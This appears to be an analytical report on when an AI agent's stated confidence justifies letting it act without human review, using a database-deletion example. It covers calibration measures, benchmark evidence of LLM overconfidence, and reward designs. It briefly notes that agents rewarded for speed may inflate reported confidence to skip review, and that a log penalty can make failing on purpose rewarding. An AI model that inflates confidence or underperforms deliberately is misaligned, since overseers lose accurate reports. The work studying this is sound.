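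The last premise concerns incentives. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks quickly, and reporting more than 98.3% confidence lets it skip review, training may raise the confidence it reports without making its actions any safer.

### Can every loss have a price?

The premise about losses is partly practical, since a company that can't estimate a loss can't calculate the threshold. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to estimate losses for insuring agents. It calculates the cost of a review from the reviewer's time, wages and overheads. To check the scale of possible losses, it uses 31 public events, including the $575 million settlement over the 2017 data breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. None of these events is an insurance claim about an AI agent, and they don't show how often such losses happen. The paper concludes only that failures by coding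 agents plausibly cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that automated financial decisions have the most extreme rare losses.

Rare, large losses can greatly raise the confidence threshold an agent should have to meet. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrong deletions cost $5,000 each and the other costs $10 million. A manager who had seen only the $5,000 losses would set the threshold at 98.3%. But the average loss is about $105,000, so the threshold should be about 99.92%.

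Even simple losses are easy to misstate. Elkan found a contradiction in the costs that came with a well-known set of German loan applications. The bank's cost was 1 for turning away an applicant who would have repaid and 0 for turning away one who would have defaulted, although the bank ends up with the same money either way. The error came from counting a missed profit as a loss while measuring the other outcomes from a different starting point. The storage company would make a similar mistake if it counted its saved storage costs twice, as a gain from deleting and as a loss from keeping.

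An action can be profitable on average and still be likely to bankrupt a company that repeats it. Suppose a company with $1 million takes an action that earns $2,000 with 99.9% probability and otherwise bankrupts it. The expected gain is $998. After 1,000 such actions, the company has a 37% chance of holding $3 million and a 63% chance of holding nothing. The average is about $1.1 million, more than the company started with, but most owners would refuse those odds.

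Decision theory can allow for this, because the owners may value their first million more than their third. If the value of money rises with its square root, the original $1 million is worth 1,000 units and taking the 1,000 actions is worth only about 637, so the owners should decline. Another approach is the gate in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which lets an agent proceed only if the expected loss is low and the probability of a loss above a set size is under a limit. A company that would accept a 1% chance of ruin over 1,000 actions could set that limit at one in 100,000 for each action. This is much stricter than comparing averages, but it still allows a confident enough agent to act alone.

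A company that counts only its own losses will review too little. Suppose a wrong deletion would cost the storage company $5,000 and its customers $995,000. The agent would need 98.3% confidence to delete without review if the company ignores its customers' losses, and 99.992% if it counts them.

Judge Learned Hand set out a similar comparison for American negligence law in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had left the previous afternoon. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help from nearby tugs, which could have kept the barge afloat. Hand wrote that an owner's duty to guard against injuring others depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the injury L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for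 failing to take precautions if B is less than PL. If the precaution always prevents the injury, this test matches the rule for review, with P as the probability of error and B as the burden of review.

A company can count other people's losses in its decision without those people having agreed to the risk. It keeps the $50 it saves by skipping a review, while its customers bear most of the danger. A critic can argue that the company has no right to make that trade for them, however small the danger. But almost everything people do puts strangers at some risk, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid driving. The objection is stronger for losses that money can't repair, such as a leaked diagnosis, and for customers who gain nothing from the agent's speed. Where the objection succeeds, making the agent more confident doesn't answer it, because the customers still haven't agreed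 to the risk.

Treating a death or a leaked diagnosis as an infinite loss gives no reason to prefer review to acting without it or to doing nothing. Some people will say that no figure is right for such a loss. If that means the loss is infinite, no confidence below 100% is enough to skip review. But review isn't enough either, because a reviewer who misses any mistakes at all leaves some chance of an infinite loss. Doing nothing may carry such a chance too, for example when an agent at a hospital has to decide whether to switch away from a failing power supply.

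People also put a value on losses without writing it down. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 60% of mistakes. If the company pays $50 for a review only when the chance of error is above one in 12,000, it is treating the loss as $1 million. Horvitz notes that even thresholds users choose directly imply some valuation of the outcomes. Elkan allows losses to be measured not only in money but also in wasted time or the severity of an illness. Derner describes the numbers in the robot's loss table as a preference rather than an estimate. Writing the preference down lets customers and regulators see it and object.

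A rough estimate of the cost of a mistake is often enough to decide whether an action needs review. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* notes that designers typically know costs only in terms such as "hard to undo". If the storage company knows only that a wrong deletion would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, the confidence threshold is between 99.92% and 99.992%. An agent with 97% confidence needs a review wherever the threshold falls in that range, while an agent that really is 99.999% likely to be right doesn't need one.

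## How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

The argument for skipping review depends on accurate confidence, and a language model has no built-in measure that provides it. Someone has to choose how to get a number from the model, and the four common methods can give different figures for the same claim.

### Where the number comes from

One source of a confidence estimate is the model's token probabilities. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the storage agent has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the database is an unused copy, the probability of "yes" can serve as its confidence. For a longer answer, engineers usually combine the probabilities of all the tokens and adjust for length. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 multiply to 0.684, and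 the cube root, 0.88, is the typical probability per token.

A confidence figure based on token probabilities depends partly on wording. An agent may be sure that a database is unused and still split its probability between "unused copy" and "old duplicate". Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note this problem in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. Companies also often withhold the token probabilities of their best models.

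Verbalised confidence is simpler to get because it only requires asking the model for a percentage. This works with any model and any kind of output, including the result of a thirty-step task.

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If nine of ten runs conclude that the database is unused, the confidence is 90%. A model that makes the same mistake every time therefore gets 100%. Two samples of a long report or program rarely match word for word, so software has to judge whether they amount to the same answer. Repeated runs can show whether an agent's diagnoses agree, but not whether the results of deleting the database would, because the agent can delete it only once.

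The remaining source is a second, smaller model that engineers train to predict whether an answer is right, using past answers they know to be right or wrong. Its inputs may be the language model's internal activity or visible behaviour, such as how many steps the agent has taken.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts a model's stated confidence using its track record, without retraining the model. The system finds the fifty most similar past tasks on which the model reported a similar confidence, and counts how many succeeded. It then shows the model this record, asks for a revised confidence, and averages that with the past success rate. Suppose the storage agent reports 97% confidence, but only 40 of the fifty similar tasks succeeded. If the agent then revises its confidence to 90%, the system reports 85%, the average of 90%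 and 80%. In tests on nine benchmarks with four models, this method separated correct results from incorrect ones at least as well as sampling the model ten times in 23 of 24 comparisons, with a tenth of the compute for generation. The method needs a store of graded past tasks, which a company may not have for deletions.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort cases into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right cases in each bin, and average the gaps:

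ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in bin b − share right in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. The result depends somewhat on how many bins the researcher chooses.

The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

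Suppose two agents assess the same ten proposed deletions, eight of which are correct. Agent A reports 80% confidence in all ten. Agent B reports 90% confidence in the eight correct ones and 60% in the two wrong ones.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which two deletions are wrong. Any threshold either lets all ten through or sends all ten to an engineer. Agent B is poorly calibrated, yet a threshold of 75% would stop both mistakes and let the other eight go ahead. If this pattern held up, the company could also correct Agent B's figures by treating 90% as almost certainly right and 60% as almost certainly wrong, but no such correction would help with Agent A.

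*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example like Agent A. The paper compares several ways of estimating whether an agent has completed its task. One method, which used token probabilities from a stand-in model, looked well calibrated but was close to chance at distinguishing successes from failures.

If an agent's overall record is good enough, the argument for skipping review can still apply even if the agent has no discrimination, meaning its confidence is no higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Discrimination matters when the record falls short and the company wants to pick out the cases that are safer than average.

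### Early findings

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues showed that modern neural networks were often overconfident when classifying images and text, and that rescaling a network's outputs with a single fitted number corrected much of this. Results for language models were more encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues reported that large models could predict fairly well which questions they would answer correctly.

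OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's token probabilities were close to calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions before training on human preferences, and much less so afterwards. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that when models with this kind of training stated their confidence in words, the figures were often better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., first released in 2023) found that the stated figures were still usually too high, though more capable models did better.

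### Recent models answering questions

On very hard questions, the models of 2025 were badly overconfident. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) asks models 2,500 expert-level questions and has them state their confidence in each answer. In August 2025, the most accurate model on its leaderboard was right about 25% of the time, with a calibration error of 50 percentage points. Calibration errors across all listed models ranged from 34 to 89 points. The exam accepted only questions that several leading models had already failed or answered no better than chance, so it shows overconfidence near its worst.

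ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested fifteen models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some involved spatial puzzles or exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts the model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among the four options and reporting 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

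More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. These improvements don't all come from better calibration, because a model can also lower its Brier score by being right more often.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models from six companies on 41 questions about invented financial documents, asking each question three times. When the models saw only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers confidence ratings of at least 90%. These ratings averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of its answers ratings of at least 90%. These ratings averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of the answers were right. When Sánchez hid the relevant documents among many others, Fable 5's ratings of at least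 90% averaged 93.5%, and 88.9% of those answers were right.

These results depend on how the answers were graded. Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers to the harder version were given with at least 80% confidence, but a provisional regrading reduced that share to about half. The original grader had rejected some correct answers because of how the models phrased them, so GPT-5.6 Sol's true gap may be smaller than measured. It would have to be far smaller for the model to meet the 98.3% threshold for a $5,000 loss. That threshold allows one mistake in sixty, and the model made about one in six under the original grading.

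### Agents predicting their own success

Agents also tend to overestimate their chances of finishing a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. Every model overestimated its chances, even after seeing its own failures. The models' decisions to accept or decline were close to those that would have maximized expected utility if their estimates had been right.

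Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to decline more contracts and earned more, mostly because they became more cautious. They got only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do.

Newer models were also far too optimistic on harder work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require an agent to change the code of a real software project. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work started and again after reading the finished code.

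| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the finished code seemed to make the assessing agent slightly worse at telling good code from bad, perhaps because plausible code raised its confidence even when the code was wrong, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Telling the agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, this instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad code about equally, so the agent got no better at distinguishing them.

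Kaddour and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success. It reduced the ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.01, which is almost perfect calibration, but this kind of correction can't improve the AUROC of 0.58. With an AUROC that low, most of the corrected estimates must lie fairly close to the 35% average, so an agent like this would hardly ever qualify to act without review.

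The timing of the estimate matters too, because an agent may have to decide on a deletion halfway through a job. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed five models with downloadable weights through long research tasks on the web. Halfway through, the models' average confidence was 77%, although only 31% of the runs went on to succeed. No measure tested at that point, including stated confidence and several based on token probabilities, had an average AUROC above 0.60. After the last step, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85, higher than the token measures. Even then, about a quarter of the failed runs ended with confidence of 90% or more.

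Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing course. An agent that is 70% confident in one line of search may drop it two steps later, so the 70% then has little to do with the final answer. On 89 command-line tasks, where each command changes the system and agents switch direction less, stated confidence halfway through had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Deleting a database is closer to command-line work than to searching the web, so results from the research tasks may understate how much an agent knows before it acts.

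Models that report the same confidence can have very different success rates. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. On one task, which involved user authentication, both GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B predicted 88%. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Across 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on average and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. A company that replaces its agent's model would therefore have to recheck its confidence threshold.

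Breaking a forecast into parts seems to improve calibration. King and colleagues split the claim that a task is complete into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "the change caused no new defects". A model estimates the probability of each claim from the agent's record, which also shows where the agent never checked that a step had worked. The system then multiplies the estimates. On three benchmarks, with agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, this method gave lower calibration errors and Brier scores than asking for a single figure, at a cost of 4 to 7 cents per estimate. King and colleagues tested it only on finished runs, but a check before a deletion would have to assess a plan whose results were not yet available.

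### Training models to give honest figures

Training often makes calibration worse because it rewards only right answers. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a confident guess costs nothing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues at MIT have the model state a confidence q with each answer, and they subtract a Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60%, but only about 0.24 if it reports 95%. For any true probability p of being right, the model gets its highest expected reward, p², by reporting p.

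Roitman explains that a logarithmic penalty also encourages a model to report its confidence honestly, but can make deliberate failure more rewarding than trying. If a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly and reports 30% confidence, its expected reward is 0.09 with the Brier penalty and about −0.31 with the logarithmic one. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under either penalty, so the model does better by trying under the Brier penalty but by failing on purpose under the logarithmic one.

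Damani and colleagues found that their reward substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, including on kinds of questions not in the training. Ordinary training of the same type made calibration worse. They tested question answering, where the model learns at once whether it was right.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extended the idea to agents whose success becomes clear only at the end of a task. The agent states its confidence at every step, and training scores each stated confidence against the final outcome. Hathidara used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in three simple text environments: household chores in ALFWorld, adventure games in TextWorld and a simulated shop in WebShop. On recorded attempts, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop.

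Some of this discrimination came from how far along the agent was. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld, though not in WebShop. When Hathidara removed the influence of those two factors, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's were near chance.

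Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare, as with Agent A. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the version of the reward.

Discrimination also improved. Among the early steps, the most confident tenth led to success 49% of the time before training and between 56% and 66% afterwards, compared with an average of 20%. The trained agent therefore still failed at least a third of the time when it was most confident. It had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, though the early steps of TextWorld showed some sign of that second ability. An engineer worried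 about one particular deletion would want to know whether that attempt was likely to succeed.

These results come from small models in toy environments, so they don't show how the training would work for a frontier model with access to live servers. The reward also favours honesty only as long as the agent has nothing else to gain from reporting high confidence.

### From answers to actions

A model that is well calibrated when answering questions may not be when taking actions. Hu and colleagues distinguish a model's confidence in a claim from its estimate of its own competence, and a model can judge one well and the other poorly. This distinction matters for the storage agent, whose 97% confidence applied to its diagnosis but not to the command.

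An action's success also depends on how the world responds, which the agent may misread. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that orders groceries. Every request to the shop's software returns a success message, and the agent reports 90% confidence. But the agent has left out the delivery slot, so the software schedules delivery for the same day, and the task fails.

Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question in *ConfidenceBench*, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, overestimated its success on the SWE-bench Pro programming tasks by 34 points. These results don't show how much of the difference comes from acting rather than answering questions, because the models were different and the programming tasks were much harder.

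Another problem is that the coding benchmarks count an attempt as successful if the resulting program passes a set of tests. Failed attempts usually harm nobody, and a successful one could in principle delete a folder that the tests don't check. An agent could therefore be perfectly calibrated about passing tests and have no useful estimate of the chance that it will destroy something.

Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they would be in everyday work, because benchmark designers choose hard tasks. Few companies would let an agent delete databases if it got two in three tasks wrong. An agent that was right 99% of the time could be overconfident by at most one percentage point on average. That point could still matter a lot, because an agent that reports 99.99% confidence and is right 99% of the time makes a hundred times as many mistakes as it predicts. Distinguishing 99.9% accuracy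 from 99.99% would take far more cases than these studies used.

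## Whether very high confidence can be verified

A company that could lose $1 million from a wrong deletion should let an agent skip a $50 check only if the agent's confidence is above about 99.992%. Any agent can report such a figure, and the most direct way to test it is to count the mistakes across many actions for which the agent reported that much confidence.

### Counting trials without a mistake

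An agent with a perfect record may still make mistakes in future. If it has a probability p of being wrong on each trial, its chance of completing n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. A hundred clean trials put a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the error rate, and lowering that limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of the rule because some were claiming that nobody had died in their series of operations.

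The table applies the same 95% standard to the earlier thresholds for a $50 check that catches 60% of mistakes.

| Loss if the action is wrong | Highest acceptable chance of error | Trials needed if none goes wrong | Trials needed if one goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 6 | 17 | 27 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 60 | 180 | 280 |
| $200,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 7,200 | 11,400 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 36,000 | 57,000 |

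The company can count only the trials in which the agent's confidence was above the threshold. If the agent is that confident about one deletion in ten, the company needs 360,000 deletions to get 36,000 that count. The trials must also be independent, so a thousand deletions based on the same belief provide little more evidence than one.

Someone also has to find out whether each deletion was right. If the people grading the trials miss four mistakes in ten, a record of n trials with no known mistakes supports an upper limit of only 5/n on the error rate. When an engineer blocks a deletion, nobody sees what it would have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with self-driving cars, where a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. It also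 shows that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

The 95% limit is stricter than an expected-loss calculation requires, because that calculation uses the average of the plausible error rates, weighted by how likely each is, rather than an upper limit. If the company starts out treating every error rate as equally likely, the average after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), so 12,000 clean trials would be enough for the $1 million loss. Another standard way of representing ignorance would require only about 6,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much such starting assumptions matter when nothing has gone wrong yet.

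They also show that a cautious estimate of an error rate can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was 1.8%. When they used an average rate based on what they knew about the test, it was 5.3%.

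### The same problem in safety-critical software

Aircraft engineers encountered this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running, they would expect to wait 114 years.

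Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and then sees it run for some period without failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within another period of the same length. After 30,000 deletions without a mistake, the observer should expect about a 50% chance of a mistake in the next 30,000.

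The storage company's target is much easier to test than an aircraft's. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. In their example, the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, so the expected test time falls to 16 days. An agent that deletes a few databases a month is similar. If a simulated deletion takes five minutes, a hundred copies of the agent could run 36,000 simulated deletions in 30 hours. The hard part is making the simulated databases resemble the company's real ones.

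A confidence of 99.992% is still higher than some regulators would let anyone claim for software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms.

### Why a low average error is not enough

A low expected calibration error (ECE) can't replace such long tests, because the ECE averages over all cases and a few overconfident claims near 100% barely affect it. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, reports 99.99% confidence in 200 of them, and gets ten of those 200 wrong. Its stated confidence implied 0.02 mistakes. If the other 9,800 decisions are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is still only 0.001, a tenth of GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE after correction.

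*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) argues that a gap at confidence c should be judged relative to 1 − c, the error rate that the confidence implies. Its measure adds 1/(1 − c) for every wrong answer and divides the total by the number of cases. Perfect calibration gives about 1, and the example above gives about 11. The paper proves that the ECE can be almost zero while this measure is arbitrarily large. But a better measure doesn't make up for too few trials. Even if all 200 of the most confident decisions had been right, the 95% upper limit on their error rate would have been 1.5%.

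In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted whether it would refuse various requests, with an expected calibration error of 0.017. Even at its highest confidence rating, it was wrong 1.7% of the time. That error rate is about what the company could accept for a $5,000 loss, but it is 200 times too high for a $1 million loss.

### When the reasoning is flawed

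An agent may calculate from assumptions that a risk is very small, instead of counting past mistakes. Suppose the storage agent assumes that programs read live databases at random times, on average every five and a half days. A live database would then have about a one-in-a-million chance of going eleven weeks without a connection, so the agent, starting from even odds, puts the risk that the database is live at about one in a million. But the assumption would be wrong if a tax program reads the database once a year.

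Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the risk only on the condition that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the agent's argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and, if the argument is flawed, the database has a 10% chance of being live. The risk is then 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.1, or about one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. It also exceeds the one-in-12,000 risk the company could accept for a $1 million loss, so it should still pay for the check.

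A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. They also estimate from hospital studies that 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. These are human error rates, and an agent's could be higher or lower.

Ord and colleagues say that doubts about an argument should raise a tiny calculated risk, because almost any other figure would be higher. This is their reply to the objection that such doubts could just as well lower it. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, since the same possible flaw would raise a calculated risk of 3% to only about 3.007%.

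Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no risk could be shown to be tiny. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument helps. For example, the agent could also search the company's code for any program that uses the database. If the argument from that search also has a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about 1.1 in a million. But real arguments are rarely so independent. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote software for the same task. Combining the versions improved reliability much less than it would have if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs were hard for every version.

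### When the setting changes

A record of past outcomes has an advantage over a calculation because it includes mistakes caused by flawed reasoning. But it applies only to conditions like those in which it was collected. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

A change of task can have the same effect on confidence. On 102 chart-reading items, Sánchez found that GPT-5.6 Sol reported 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. On the questions about financial documents, it was about as confident but scored much lower. A company that had checked the model only on charts would have trusted it far too much on financial documents.

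Trials run before conditions change can still provide some evidence afterwards. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's winter record can count towards evidence of its safety in summer. In the paper's example, an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter can count 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios as only about 120 summer ones.

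The same doubt applies to a new version of the model. At a hundred relevant deletions a day, the company would need almost a year to record 36,000, and it may replace the model before then.

### Choosing the action that looks best

An agent that searches for something to delete will tend to pick a database whose safety it has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. This gap shrinks when one option really is much better than the others. It is 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart, according to Smith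 and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced a figure of 0.22.

Suppose the storage agent looks at twenty databases, each with a 95% chance of being unused. Its estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 91% and 99%, so they are right on average. The highest of the twenty estimates will be 98.6% on average, and there is an 84% chance that at least one will exceed 98.3%, the threshold for deleting without review when the potential loss is $5,000. A database deleted on the basis of such an estimate still has a 5% chance of being in use, about three times the 1.7% that the threshold allows.

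Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards what is typical for similar options, and move noisier estimates further. In this example the differences are all noise, so every estimate would return to 95%. An agent that is calibrated at every level of confidence has in effect already made this correction. Checking only that its average confidence matches its average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

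### Getting more from the evidence

Companies can pool their records, so a thousand companies with 36 relevant deletions each would have 36,000 together. Littlewood and Strigini accept that records from many copies of a product have, in some cases, demonstrated very high reliability. Their example is the Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But a pooled record can hide poor performance by the agent at a few companies. If the agent's error rate were one in 500 at ten of the companies, there would still be about an even chance of seeing no mistakes in their 360 deletions.

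Using what engineers already know about the system can also reduce the number of trials. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) does this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, and the method uses the least favourable set of detailed beliefs consistent with it.

Suppose the company is 90% confident that its agent's error rate is at most one in a million, and wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. In the least favourable case, the other 10% is the chance that the rate is just above one in 10,000, which takes the most error-free trials to rule out. The odds that the agent meets this target then start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 7,500 error-free trials. The rule of three would require 30,000. If the company starts with only 10% confidence, it needs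 about 52,000.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Under the classical method, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million miles with a strong prior belief in the cars' safety and 476 million with a weak one.

The saving therefore depends on having good grounds for the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for cars these grounds could come from simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately, such as one that stops the car. A language model's own reasoning offers no comparable basis for 90% confidence in a one-in-a-million error rate, but a small program that blocks any deletion without a tested backup might provide one.

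These problems are much less serious for small losses. Verifying the $5,000 threshold takes about 180 clean trials. At a hundred relevant deletions a day, the company could collect those in two days while engineers still review every deletion. A one-in-1,000 chance of flawed reasoning also matters little when the acceptable chance of error is one in 60.

A company can sometimes reduce a large potential loss instead of trying to verify very high confidence. Littlewood and Strigini similarly suggest designing the system around a piece of software so that nobody has to rely on the software being almost perfect. For example, if keeping deleted databases for thirty days reduces the expected loss per wrong deletion from $1 million to $5,000, the company needs 180 clean trials instead of 36,000.

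## Abstaining and deferring when unsure

An agent that makes too many mistakes to work alone may still be reliable on some cases. In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence is high enough and abstains otherwise. Chow's rule sets the confidence cut-off according to how harmful an error is compared with an abstention. A company that can't quantify that comparison can instead choose the error rate it will accept and see how many cases the agent can still handle.

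### Trading coverage for accuracy

Suppose engineers at the storage company have graded 1,000 deletions that the agent proposed. They sort the deletions by the agent's confidence, pick a cut-off, and count the mistakes above it, then repeat the count with other cut-offs. Coverage is the share of deletions above the cut-off, which the agent would have made without review.

| Cut-off | Deletions made alone | Mistakes | Coverage | Error rate |
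|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| 80% | 800 | 16 | 80% | 2% |
| 90% | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1% |
| 95% | 400 | 1 | 40% | 0.25% |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 10% | 1% |

The confidence figures don't have to be calibrated for this to work, because only their order matters.

Raising the cut-off from 95% to 99% increases the error rate, because the one remaining mistake was among the deletions the agent was surest about. A single mistake in 100 could be chance. But if an agent is regularly wrong when it is most confident, a stricter cut-off won't help.

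The error rate above a confidence cut-off is also an average, which can hide a group of deletions that need review. If a wrong deletion costs $5,000 and a $50 check catches 60% of mistakes, checking saves money on average when more than one deletion in 60 is wrong. Deletions above a 90% cut-off might average one mistake in 100, while the 200 with confidence between 90% and 95% include five mistakes, or one in 40. Checking those 200 would cost $10,000 and prevent an expected $15,000 of damage.

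### What the guarantees promise

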